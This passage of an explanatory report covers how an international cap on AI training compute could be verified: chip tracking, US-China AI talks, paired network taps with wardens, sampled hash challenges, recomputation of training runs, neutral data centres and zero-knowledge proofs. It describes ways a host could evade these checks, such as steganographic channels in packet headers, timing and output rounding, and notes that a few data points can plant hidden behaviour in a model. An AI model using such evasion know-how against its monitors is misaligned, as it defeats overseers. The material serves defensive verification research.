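The chip industry questioned whether tracking was possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least as it applies to tracking chips whose owners cooperate.

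In early December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the final text was due within days. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

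Even a reliable location check could not replace a compute meter. It could show that 10,000 chips were in Malaysia, but not whether they were training a model or who was using them. A Chinese company can rent such chips over the internet. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued separate rules to restrict this kind of remote access. China opposed the rules.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

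Despite these disputes, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents, after a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and the State Council promised it "in November". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or monitoring equipment.

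On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected that, besides the incident channel, the two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the presidents' next meeting to advance the dialogue, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

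Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November.

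Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted people to take part in any military decision involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such a promise would be even harder to check than a cap on training. Petrie and colleagues considered putting guarantee processors in military systems such as drones, but found it very difficult to stop the owner from replacing them in a conflict.

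The incident channel is more modest. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Each would still depend on the other's account. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

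## Recording a data centre's traffic with paired devices instead of a shared chip

Aarne and Petrie suggested that two rival blocs could each put a processor beside every AI chip, but both blocs would still have to trust the circuit that compares the two outputs. Cankaya and colleagues move the checking to the cables that lead out of the data centre and let each side bring its own processors. These check one another's work, so the two sides never have to trust the same processor. The shared parts are simple optical components that copy light or let it travel in only one direction.

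The idea came out of a research challenge on technical AI governance held by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. Cankaya calls the principle "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

The device keeps a lasting record of everything that enters or leaves the data centre, stored as hashes, whereas the compute meter counts operations. The inspector can later ask the host to account for any part of that record. Suppose the host has declared that 100,000 chips only answer customers' questions, but secretly trains a new model on some of them. The device would not detect the training itself, but to benefit from the new model, the host has to get either the model or its answers out of the building, and that traffic would leave hashes that no declared work explains.

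### One packet on its way out

Data cross a network in packets. Each packet has a payload, such as part of a chatbot's answer, and headers with addresses and other details the network needs. When a packet carries the next word of an answer to a customer, the word takes up only a few bytes, but the standard format around it brings the payload to about 200 bytes.

The packet first passes through an "active warden", a device that removes unneeded variation. Network rules let the sender choose some header values freely, and the sender can hide information in those choices, as Simmons showed with digital signatures. The warden overwrites some of these values with fixed ones, such as zeros, and others with random numbers that the two sides have generated together. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right connection. It also holds packets briefly and releases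 them on a fixed schedule, because a sender can hide information in their timing.

An optical splitter copies the traffic, and the inspector's processor hashes a packet's payload, usually together with the payloads of neighbouring packets. The hash then leaves on a separate fibre.

The inspector's processor has now received the customer's answer in readable form, so the host needs to be sure that only the hash gets out. A second splitter, on the fibre carrying the hash, gives the host a copy. The host also has the original packets, so it calculates the hash itself and compares the two. Each group of packets has only one correct hash, so the processor can't hide a message in its choice of hash.

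The inspector's processor could still vary the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent this, the host sends the hash through its own device, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light with new timing. The host's device could alter the hash, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the inspector's processor, which compares it with what it sent. Both sides store the hash and record when it arrived.

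This arrangement settles the host's side of the dispute over the last private access. The host can check every hash that comes out of the inspector's processor, so it does not have to open the processor to look for a transmitter. The inspector has less assurance, because its processor stands in the host's building and the host could tamper with it to try to leave packets out of the record.

The device also needs readable traffic. Encryption from the internet usually ends at a gateway just inside the data centre, so Cankaya and colleagues place the device behind that gateway. If the host encrypts its internal traffic as well, it can store the keys and provide them later. Some of Nvidia's newer security features would make this difficult, because they protect customers from a dishonest host by hiding the keys even from the data centre's operator. Even an honest host could then be unable to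 account for its traffic. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, considers such encryption an exception in AI data centres today but expects the problem to grow.

### What an inspector looks for in a splitter

The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibres melted together over a short stretch, so that part of the light crosses from one to the other. It has no transistors, memory or power supply, so it cannot detect a trigger or store secret data. A related component, the optical isolator, lets light through in one direction and blocks it in the other.

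An examiner therefore only has to confirm that the splitter contains no electronics, rather than compare cells with a design file. The online version of Cankaya's system overview, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at very short notice and destroy it if necessary.

Splitting does weaken the signal. Engineers express the loss in decibels (dB), calculated from the share *f* of the light that continues along each path:

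loss = −10 log₁₀(*f*)

If a splitter diverts a tenth of the light, the main signal loses about 0.5 dB and the copy is 10 dB weaker than the original. Diverting a twentieth reduces the main signal's loss to 0.2 dB, but the copy is then 13 dB weaker than the original and harder to read. These losses are a serious constraint on the faster links inside the data centre, but they matter little at its edge, where the warden receives each packet and sends out a fresh signal anyway.

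The splitter only copies the light, so each side would also need its own receiver, with a complicated signal processor, to turn the copy back into bits. Because the receivers are separate, a trojan in one would not automatically deceive the other side. But each side must still be able to trust its own equipment, and Cankaya notes that securing such processors even for one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. He considers a chip untrusted unless the party relying on it made and assembled it domestically. A country without a chip industry would struggle to meet that standard.

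The paper recommends using FPGAs as the processors. These are the programmable chips that Sandia chose for its information barrier. A saboteur at the chip factory would not know which circuit the buyer would load. A rival still could not confirm by inspection that an FPGA was free of tampering, but in this design the rival checks the output instead.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

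The warden cannot use fixed values for every header field, because some values must be unpredictable. Otherwise, an outsider could guess them and take over a customer's connection. But a party that supplied the random numbers could choose them to carry a message.

The host and the inspector therefore each bring a number generator and combine the results in a coin-flip protocol. Each generator picks a number and first publishes a commitment to it, such as a hash, which fixes the number without revealing it. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers, and each side checks that the other's number matches its commitment. They then compare the numbers bit by bit and write 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree:

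| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Host's number | 1011 |
| Inspector's number | 0110 |
| Shared number | 1101 |

If either side's number is random, the shared number is random too, whatever the other side chose, so each side only has to trust its own generator. The host has to commit to its number before seeing the inspector's. If it saw 0110 first, it could obtain any result it liked, for example 0000 by also choosing 0110. The numbers used in practice would be much longer than four bits, so that nobody could guess them from their hashes.

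The generators prepare the random numbers in bulk and the warden uses them in a fixed order, so packets don't have to wait for a number to be generated. Both sides can watch the warden's output through splitters and confirm that it used the right number in each place.

### Challenging a few thousand records

A hash is useful to the inspector only if the host can later produce the data behind it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If every token is sent in its own 200-byte payload, the data centre sends out 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1.26 million terabytes a year. At early 2026 prices, the disk drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it ignores compression and assumes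 a very wasteful format.

The inspector stores only the hashes. Storing one hash per packet would take 200,000 terabytes a year, but one per 100 packets would take 2,000.

Grouping packets also protects the host from an inspector who tries to guess the data behind a hash, a risk that Glaser's warhead template shared. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 200,000, so an inspector could easily guess a one-token message, but longer messages soon have too many possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month if it tried only plausible text. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

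The groups of packets that are hashed together don't have to match customers' requests. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers take up 120 and 70 packets. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. The host keeps an index of which answers each hash covers, so it can find the right data when the inspector challenges a hash. The host then enters that data into a secure facility, which tests whether the declared work produces it but does not show it to the inspector.

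The inspector picks the hashes at random, and the arithmetic is the same as for dismantling a random sample of chips. If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Unlike dismantling a chip, a challenge leaves the record intact and uses only computing time.

In a data centre of 100,000 chips, 0.1 per cent of the traffic is roughly the output of 100 chips. Smaller violations take longer to catch. If one record in 10,000 is false, a batch of 3,200 challenges has a 27 per cent chance of including a false record, and ten batches have a 96 per cent chance. A host that cheats every day risks being caught every day, but one that sends out a single short message is much less likely to be caught, because 3,200 challenges would almost never include the one false record among a billion.

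### A leak in the answers themselves

A challenge gives a clear result only if repeating the computation produces the same answer. On AI chips the answers often differ slightly, because the chips round as they add and the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on details such as how many customers the chip is serving at once. A tiny difference can occasionally change which token the model picks.

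An inspector who insisted on a perfect match would accuse honest hosts, so the check has to tolerate some deviations. Those deviations could also hide information, which Cankaya and colleagues regard as by far the largest remaining leak.

They put it at about 0.1 bits per output token. The figure comes from work by Rinberg and colleagues in 2025 on one mid-sized language model, in which the hidden information stayed below 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be

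200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At 40 megabits (5 megabytes) a second, the host could send out a one-terabyte model in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Without any check on the outputs, it could do so in about 20 minutes at the theoretical maximum rate. The check slows the host by a factor of nearly 200, but two days is still far too short for a treaty meant to stop secret models from leaving.

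This worst case assumes that every chip runs at full capacity and the host controls all the answers. If the host could use only 1 per cent of the output, the same model would take more than seven months. But the 0.1-bit figure comes from one model and one way of checking it, and a treaty would cover many models.

Cankaya's note on network taps gives a much lower estimate of the hidden capacity of a constrained connection, of the order of 100 bits a second. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 2,500 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 400,000, presumably because the lower one assumes that other measures have already stopped most of the leakage through the answers. Cankaya calls the lower figure a rough estimate that needs testing against real traffic, and considers the true capacity the most important unknown in judging whether taps at the edge are enough.

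### Making outputs exactly reproducible

Cankaya and colleagues' main reply is to remove the tolerance. If the facility knows the order of every addition, it can work out the exact result, down to the last bit, and reject any answer that differs. The host would have to log the model, chip type and software versions it used, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. The facility could then repeat the computation on identical hardware or imitate the chip's arithmetic in software.

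Some evidence suggests that this is practical. The paper cites work by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, showing that language models can give identical outputs under fixed conditions. It also cites software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 for one of its leading models. DeepSeek reports little loss of speed, although Cankaya and colleagues call the overhead "supposedly" minimal.

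However, the results hold under fixed conditions, and a large data centre constantly changes its batches, software and hardware. A single missing log entry could therefore make an honest answer impossible to reproduce. Identical hardware may also be scarce years later. Cankaya has written a program that imitates a chip's arithmetic for a small model with 4 billion parameters, but he describes it as a proof of concept, not optimised for speed. The paper's conclusion still lists the leak as the main open problem.

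A second option is for the warden to add a little randomness to the model's choices, just enough to mask the rounding differences. The warden would have to exchange data with the chips for every token. Cankaya and colleagues expect each exchange to take only microseconds, while producing a token takes about 30 milliseconds. They suggest the method in principle and have not shown that the model's answers would remain as good.

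Even if answers were perfectly reproducible, the host could still leak smaller amounts of information. The pattern of apparent hardware failures, for example, could carry about 1,000 bits a day. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take more than 20 million years, but a secret result can be much shorter than a model, and a few thousand bits are enough for a paragraph of text. Cankaya and colleagues consider it futile to try to stop every bit, and recommend monitoring how the chips are used as well, so that the host has little spare capacity to produce a secret result. The design also sets no limit on information hidden in incoming traffic, because customers can write whatever they like.

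### From simulation to hardware

Cankaya and colleagues report a software simulation but no hardware demonstration. The simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much.

Much of the hardware already exists in other settings. The German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based taps to record trading traffic, and in 2020 Xing and colleagues built a warden from a programmable network switch that worked at 100 gigabits a second. But in each case one party owns and trusts the device. The cross-checks between rivals are new and have no track record. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also leaves open how one side's processor could raise the alarm about a disagreement if the other side wanted to suppress the alarm.

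A trial would need only one AI server, one gateway and one checking server, and development would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, according to the paper. For a data centre of 200,000 chips, Cankaya estimates $885,000 in materials, even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates for a comparable site. The $885,000 does not include guards or other building security.

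Amodo Design, a hardware company, has compared types of tap and is investigating whether passive splitters can handle the fastest links. *Fides*, an independent open-source project, reproduces some of the grades from Amodo's review of the field, in which Amodo rated the development of new types of tap "not started" and the development of wardens "not on track".

*Fides* is a software testbed. In its demonstration, a simulated device hid a secret training step in batches of permitted work. Each check had about a 46 per cent chance of exposing the step, and the third check found it. Because the activity records were artificial, the demonstration confirms the arithmetic of sampling but does not test how a real tap would perform.

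### A sealed and guarded building

The record can't be relied on if the host has another way to communicate with its chips. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) states that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. A forgotten cable would defeat them, and a signal sent by radio or over the power line might too. The paper by Cankaya and colleagues assumes a sealed building but does not explain how to achieve one.

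The system overview also proposes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters and the equipment they touch. The inspector would install sensors that detect suspicious radio and sound signals and transmit only an alarm. Inspectors would also examine the optical parts and the sensors at random. To guard against bribery or recruitment, the host could insist on inspection teams with mixed backgrounds whose members watch one another. Cankaya has not yet worked out how the parties would install the taps securely or power them.

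With paired devices, nobody has to prove that a chip is free of trojans, but the inspector has to keep its equipment safe on the host's premises for years. MacArthur and colleagues considered that extremely difficult even for a single instrument. Still, guarding a building is at least a familiar task, and guards can spot a new cable more easily than an examiner can spot a changed transistor.

### Why training is harder to record

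This design suits chips that are answering questions, because the useful traffic is small. In Cankaya's example, a unit of 256 chips sends customers less than 1 gigabit a second. During training, the chips also have to exchange intermediate results with one another. The links from the same unit to other units can carry about 205,000 gigabits a second, roughly 270,000 times as much. Storing all the traffic at that rate would be infeasible.

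Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link between units to copy the traffic. The copies would go to an optical switch, which would send one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Capturing 0.01 per cent of the traffic would produce about 20 gigabits a second, which he expects a single FPGA could handle. The host could not predict which exchange the inspector would capture, and each exchange contains so many numbers that it would be hard to pass off as part of a different run. He estimates that the equipment would cost about 0.2 per cent of the unit's price, rising to 1.5 per cent for taps deeper inside the unit.

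The weak signal is a bigger obstacle here. The fastest links have little light to spare, and the splitter takes some of it. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that received power already varies widely between links. Cankaya infers that even a loss of half a decibel would noticeably increase failures across a large site, and a brief interruption on one link can disrupt an entire training run. On the next generation of links, the copy would probably need to be amplified.

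Many of the shortest connections use copper instead of glass, and a splitter cannot copy an electrical signal. Tapping copper would require active electronics and the cooperation of the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters. More than 9,000 of Google's chips can also work together in one group, so if the inspector had taps only between groups, a whole leading-edge training run could finish without sending any traffic through a tap. The inspector would then depend on taps at the edge of the building and on the links to storage, which the host uses to load training data and save copies of the model.

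Under a treaty that caps training compute, the paired devices are best suited to showing that a data centre which claims only to answer questions does only that. For a data centre that openly trains models, they would provide samples to compare with the host's account of the training run.

### Faults that look like cheating

If the inspector challenges a record and the hash does not match, the host may have lied, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that the mismatch itself does not show its cause. The host can cheat and blame the equipment if the inspector accepts every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every one as a violation.

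Innocent faults would be common. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from failure rates during the training of Meta's Llama 3, that a data centre of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Most would interrupt work rather than corrupt a record. But if even one challenge in 10,000 failed for an innocent reason, an inspector who made 3,200 challenges a day would find an unexplained mismatch about every three days.

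The inspector could also rig its equipment to cause faults, because each refusal to release a result reveals a little about the secret data inside. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate anything above it. He also wants extensive tests before deployment to learn which false alarms occur and why.

After that, the parties would need a procedure in which the host reveals more and more until both sides can tell an error from a violation. Cankaya's draft leaves this procedure for negotiators to devise. At Votkinsk, the Soviet side could open the canister and let the inspectors count the missile's stages. The equivalent for an AI company might be to show a rival its code or its customers' data.

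## Checking a declared training run by recomputation or mathematical proof

The paired devices record what leaves a data centre, but a cap on training compute concerns what happens inside. An inspector who knows how many chips the host has can start with an account of their capacity. Besides the chips' number, peak speed and running time, this depends on their utilisation, the share of peak speed that they reach in practice. For 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the capacity is

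100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

The host then has to explain how it used this capacity. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token of training data, so the inspector can estimate the size of a declared training run. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^26 operations.

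Suppose that the treaty obliges the host to declare every training run above 10^25 operations. Its account might look like this:

| Item | Operations |
|---|---|
| One declared training run | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Answering customers' questions | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Small experiments | 0.3 × 10^26 |
| Total declared | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Estimated capacity | 3.46 × 10^26 |
| Gap | 0.26 × 10^26 |

The gap of 2.6 × 10^25 operations is large enough for two undeclared runs. It could also exist because some chips stood idle or the software ran slower than the inspector assumed. If the host declared more operations than its listed chips could perform, the inspector would suspect that the host owned unlisted chips.

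The weak point of this account is utilisation, which a host could understate. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained one model with ordinary software on different numbers of chips. Utilisation was 40.5 per cent on eight chips but only 26.6 per cent on 48, because the chips spent more time exchanging data. In the example, each percentage point is worth 8.6 × 10^24 operations, nearly a whole run at the threshold, so a host that reached 40 per cent and claimed 27 could hide about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The account can therefore rule out very large hidden runs, but the inspector also needs evidence of what individual chips did.

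### Saved snapshots and a training transcript

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to get that evidence. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each AI chip briefly stops the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. The host keeps this snapshot, and the chip stores its hash where the host cannot change it.
2. The host keeps a transcript of every training run. This contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and complete copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
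3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the host has to produce the snapshot and a transcript that leads to it. The two sides then rerun parts of the transcript to see whether it is genuine.

The snapshots have to come at random moments, or the host could load a harmless model just before each one. They are strong evidence because each contains millions or billions of numbers that another training run would be extremely unlikely to reproduce.

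The number of inspections needed depends on how many chips a hidden run uses. At full speed, just under 4 per cent of the host's 100,000 chips could carry out about 10^25 operations in a month. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the chips in that run will have saved at least one. Inspecting one randomly chosen chip would then have about a 3.6 per cent chance of exposing the run, and inspecting 63 chips a month would give a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Shavit puts the total at 771 inspections a year. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the threshold, since a snapshot from the first half of a run would not prove that the run later exceeded the threshold.

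Rerunning the whole transcript would cost as much as the original training, so the inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Starting from the first checkpoint of a pair, *W*(*i*), the checking computer repeats the next *k* training steps with the recorded data and obtains *W*′(*i*+*k*). The segment passes if

‖*W*(*i*+*k*) − *W*′(*i*+*k*)‖ < *ε*

The bars denote the distance between the two sets of parameters, and *ε* is the agreed tolerance. Jia and colleagues devised this test in 2021 to settle disputes about who owned a model, and researchers later found ways to fool it.

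An arms-control inspector faces a harder problem, because the host knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training. For example, it could report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from random parameters. Shavit would require every run to start from parameters that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the inspector can check them. The host could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training begins. That is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training. Shavit left the design of a provably secure test as an open problem.

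The scheme also needs AI chips to save accurate snapshots using software signed by the chips' maker, so the doubts about attestation apply here too. Chips used for other heavy computing, such as climate models, would have to be exempt until somebody finds a reliable way to distinguish that work from training.

### Getting the same numbers twice

An inspector who retrained the whole model could not expect to get the same parameters. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs with different random starting values produce different but equally valid models. Even with identical starting values, the rounding differences that complicate checks on a model's answers also occur in training. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that they can appear on different hardware, or on the same hardware with a different schedule, and build up over a long run.

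Differences between the original run and the recomputation stay small over a few steps, so Shavit's test allows a tolerance. More recent proposals also allow one, so that the host can keep its normal software. *OVIG* (2026) argues that exact replay is difficult to deploy in training software optimised for speed. It compares gradients, the corrections that training applies to the parameters at each step, and accepts deviations within a limit found by experiment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) splits training into blocks that several computers can check at the same time. It relies on chips with protected areas for secret data, so the customer still has to trust the chip maker.

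How much a tolerance matters depends on what the treaty limits. If it limits compute, a host could hardly pass off an extra 10^25 operations as rounding error. But Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few data points are enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and that approximate checks could miss them.

They therefore trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same result. Their software adds numbers in the same order and rounds them in the same way on every type of chip. It calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so the result does not depend on how the chips divide the work. An auditor can replay a step on a single ordinary computer, even though the original run used 48 Nvidia H100 chips.

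This exactness slowed training. Open-1B's training reached about 5 per cent utilisation and took about five times as long as it would have with well-optimised ordinary software. At that rate, a training run that normally takes 100 days would take about 500. *Verde* (2025) had earlier reported an overhead of only about 60 per cent for the same software library on one older chip. Open-1B's training run was also small, at about 4.5 × 10^21 operations. A run at the 10^25 threshold would be more than 2,000 times larger.

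Part of the slowdown comes from requiring the same result on every kind of chip. The host can avoid this if the checking computer uses the same chips and software or imitates them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes Cankaya's emulator for one such chip. To build it, he fed one of the chip's special instructions every possible 32-bit input, stored the outputs in a table, and worked out the order in which the chip's standard programs add numbers. The host can then run at full speed, as long as it records the necessary details.

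That emulator replays a model's answers but not its training. A commenter on Cankaya's draft came to accept exact replay for answers but still considered training harder, because its results are not repeatable by default. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on answers and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

### Fingerprints at every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the computation needed for checking by replaying only a few training steps and keeping a record of every step. At each step, their program adds three items to a signed chain of records: a fingerprint of the parameters, a hash of the training data, and a hash of the optimiser's state (the running averages that influence the next correction).

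To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies each table of parameters *θ* by a fixed, much narrower table *Q* and hashes the product *θQ*. A secret change *Δ* leaves the fingerprint unchanged only if *ΔQ* is zero. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter many parameters at once, which makes it easier to detect when someone replays the step. When they tried to alter a model without changing its fingerprint, they could not meaningfully change its behaviour without damaging its normal performance.

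With 1 per cent of the steps replayed, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. If replay were the only check, a cheater who falsified 300 steps would have about a 5 per cent chance of going undetected, and one who falsified a single step would have a 99 per cent chance.

However, a treaty inspector could not rely on this version. The program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own computer, and its code is deliberately hard to read to protect it. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour or extract its secrets. That may be reasonable for a competition between university researchers, but a state would assign its best engineers to break that program.

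All these methods check only runs that the host has declared. To find an undeclared run, the inspector still needs the capacity account, the snapshots or the recorded traffic.

### Who can run the check

The checking computer needs the host's model, training data and settings in readable form, so the two sides would again dispute who supplies it. A computer supplied by the host could be rigged to report a match every time, and one supplied by the inspector could copy the host's secrets. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The host would load its data into the cluster, and only the result of the check would come out.

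This cluster is the AI equivalent of an information barrier, and it needs chips that both sides trust, a requirement other schemes try to avoid. Establishing that trust is a smaller problem than it would be for a whole data centre, because the cluster checks only samples and can work slowly. But it still has to repeat parts of a leading company's training, so simple old processors would not be enough. Shavit expected that maintaining compatible clusters could be quite challenging.

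### Three computers in a sealed room

Cankaya's design replaces the shared cluster with at least three small ones in a guarded room inside the host's data centre. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The clusters come from different supply chains and share as little code as possible, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. The installation might take up only three server racks.

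The inspector sends in the hashes it wants to check through a one-way link. The host supplies the matching data and its record of how the computation ran. Optical splitters give every computer the same input, and each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the treaty's rules. The three computers then compare their conclusions, and if they all agree, the result leaves the room through the same kind of cross-checked link that carries the paired devices' hashes. When nothing is wrong, the inspector learns only that the challenged records passed.

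The check can fail in three ways. If the host's data are missing or do not match the hashes, the host has failed the challenge. If the data match but the computation gives a different result, the host may have lied about the work or recorded the wrong settings. If the three computers disagree with one another, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The design requires three different computers to produce identical results. Otherwise, even uncompromised machines will get different results and block one another. *Verde*'s method might help, since it can resolve a disagreement about a training run by repeating only small segments of it.

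Each side also needs AI chips fast enough to repeat the work, and hardly any country can make these entirely by itself. Cankaya therefore divides each side's equipment into a simple controller, which that side trusts completely, and fast commercial chips, which it does not fully trust. The controller gives the fast chips the inputs but withholds the host's claimed answer, so a rigged chip cannot simply repeat it. A host that had rigged the chip might still hide a short answer in the inputs, which it also supplies, but a complete set of updated parameters would be much harder to hide.

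The closest existing design that Cankaya found is TrustGuard, in which a small trusted device checks an untrusted processor's work before releasing any output. Its makers prototyped the checking device in only 3,543 lines of hardware description code. But TrustGuard relies on one device that everyone trusts, so it does not test the agreement among rivals. Aircraft, trains and spacecraft also compare results from several computers, mostly to guard against breakdowns rather than sabotage.

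The host has more to lose in this room than anywhere else in the system. A leak of a few bits at the edge of the data centre might be tolerable, because it would do little to help the host hide a training run. But inside the room, the inspector's programmable computer handles the host's model and its customers' data, and Cankaya considers even a single-digit number of leaked bits potentially serious. A few shared rooms would be easier to protect than one in every data centre, but the host would have to send its data off site.

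### A data centre on neutral ground

*Verification for International AI Governance* extends the idea of a shared room. Under its plan, the host trains its models in a data centre that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. Security features in the AI chips, or devices on the network, produce hashes of the work. The host later takes the data behind those hashes to a second data centre, and the inspector brings its own tests, which may also be secret. This second centre runs the tests, gives both sides the result and deletes the data.

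The two sides would build, maintain and guard the second data centre together. A third country or an international institution would run it, but nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. The report suggests that the best location may be a country not strongly aligned with either side. The inspector would fear that the host could interfere with the tests if the data centre were in the host's country, and the host would fear for its secrets if it were in the inspector's.

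Someone could still seize a data centre on neutral ground, so each side might reserve the right to erase or destroy every device in it that has a memory, without asking the other. Having several such data centres in different countries would prevent any one government from gaining influence by threatening to close the one it hosts.

Choosing the hardware to put inside is harder. The Oxford report accepts that nobody can fully verify a finished leading-edge chip and still use it. It suggests that the parties could jointly produce simpler verification hardware in older factories. But the tests would run on chips with confidential computing, a set of features that keep data hidden even from the computer's owner and attest which program is running. The parties would then rely on the chip maker again, a dependence that Cankaya's three separate computers are meant to avoid.

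The people who could check such a building are also scarce. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including graduate students. Another expert put the number in Europe at 200 or more.

According to the Oxford report, construction could plausibly start at once, although some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. The report describes whether neutral data centres are feasible as one of the major questions for AI verification. Under its proposal, human assessors could look at the secret data as a last resort if automated tests could not settle a dispute. Because they could not forget what they had seen, they might have to live apart from most of society for a time.

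### A demonstration among cooperating parties

A small part of this procedure has already worked. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by OpenMined (a non-profit that develops privacy software), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation in a way that let each keep its own data secret. A treaty inspector would need this mutual secrecy too, because a host that knew the exact tests in advance could prepare a model to pass them.

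The demonstration relied on the same family of technologies as confidential computing, which Nvidia offers on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. The participants had to trust that the hardware kept the data hidden and accurately reported which code it ran. They also wanted the demonstration to succeed, and Harack mentions no attempt by any of them to break into the hardware. He describes analyzing private data, not recomputing a training run.

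Harack, who also led the Oxford report, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, at least as a start. He does not expect it to protect state secrets if a country such as the United States or China tries hard to break it, because its designers did not have such attackers in mind. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that organisations can agree on code and run it on data that neither shows the other, but it is little evidence of whether rival states could trust the computer.

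### Proofs that need no shared computer

A zero-knowledge proof of computation would remove the need for a shared computer. The host runs the calculation on its own machines and produces a mathematical proof that the result is correct. The inspector checks the proof on its own computer and learns nothing else about the secret inputs. Glaser adapted this idea to warheads using bubble detectors, but a proof of computation consists entirely of numbers.

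In the usual notation, there is a public calculation *C*, a public input *x*, a public result *y* and a secret *w*. The host proves that it knows some *w* for which

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

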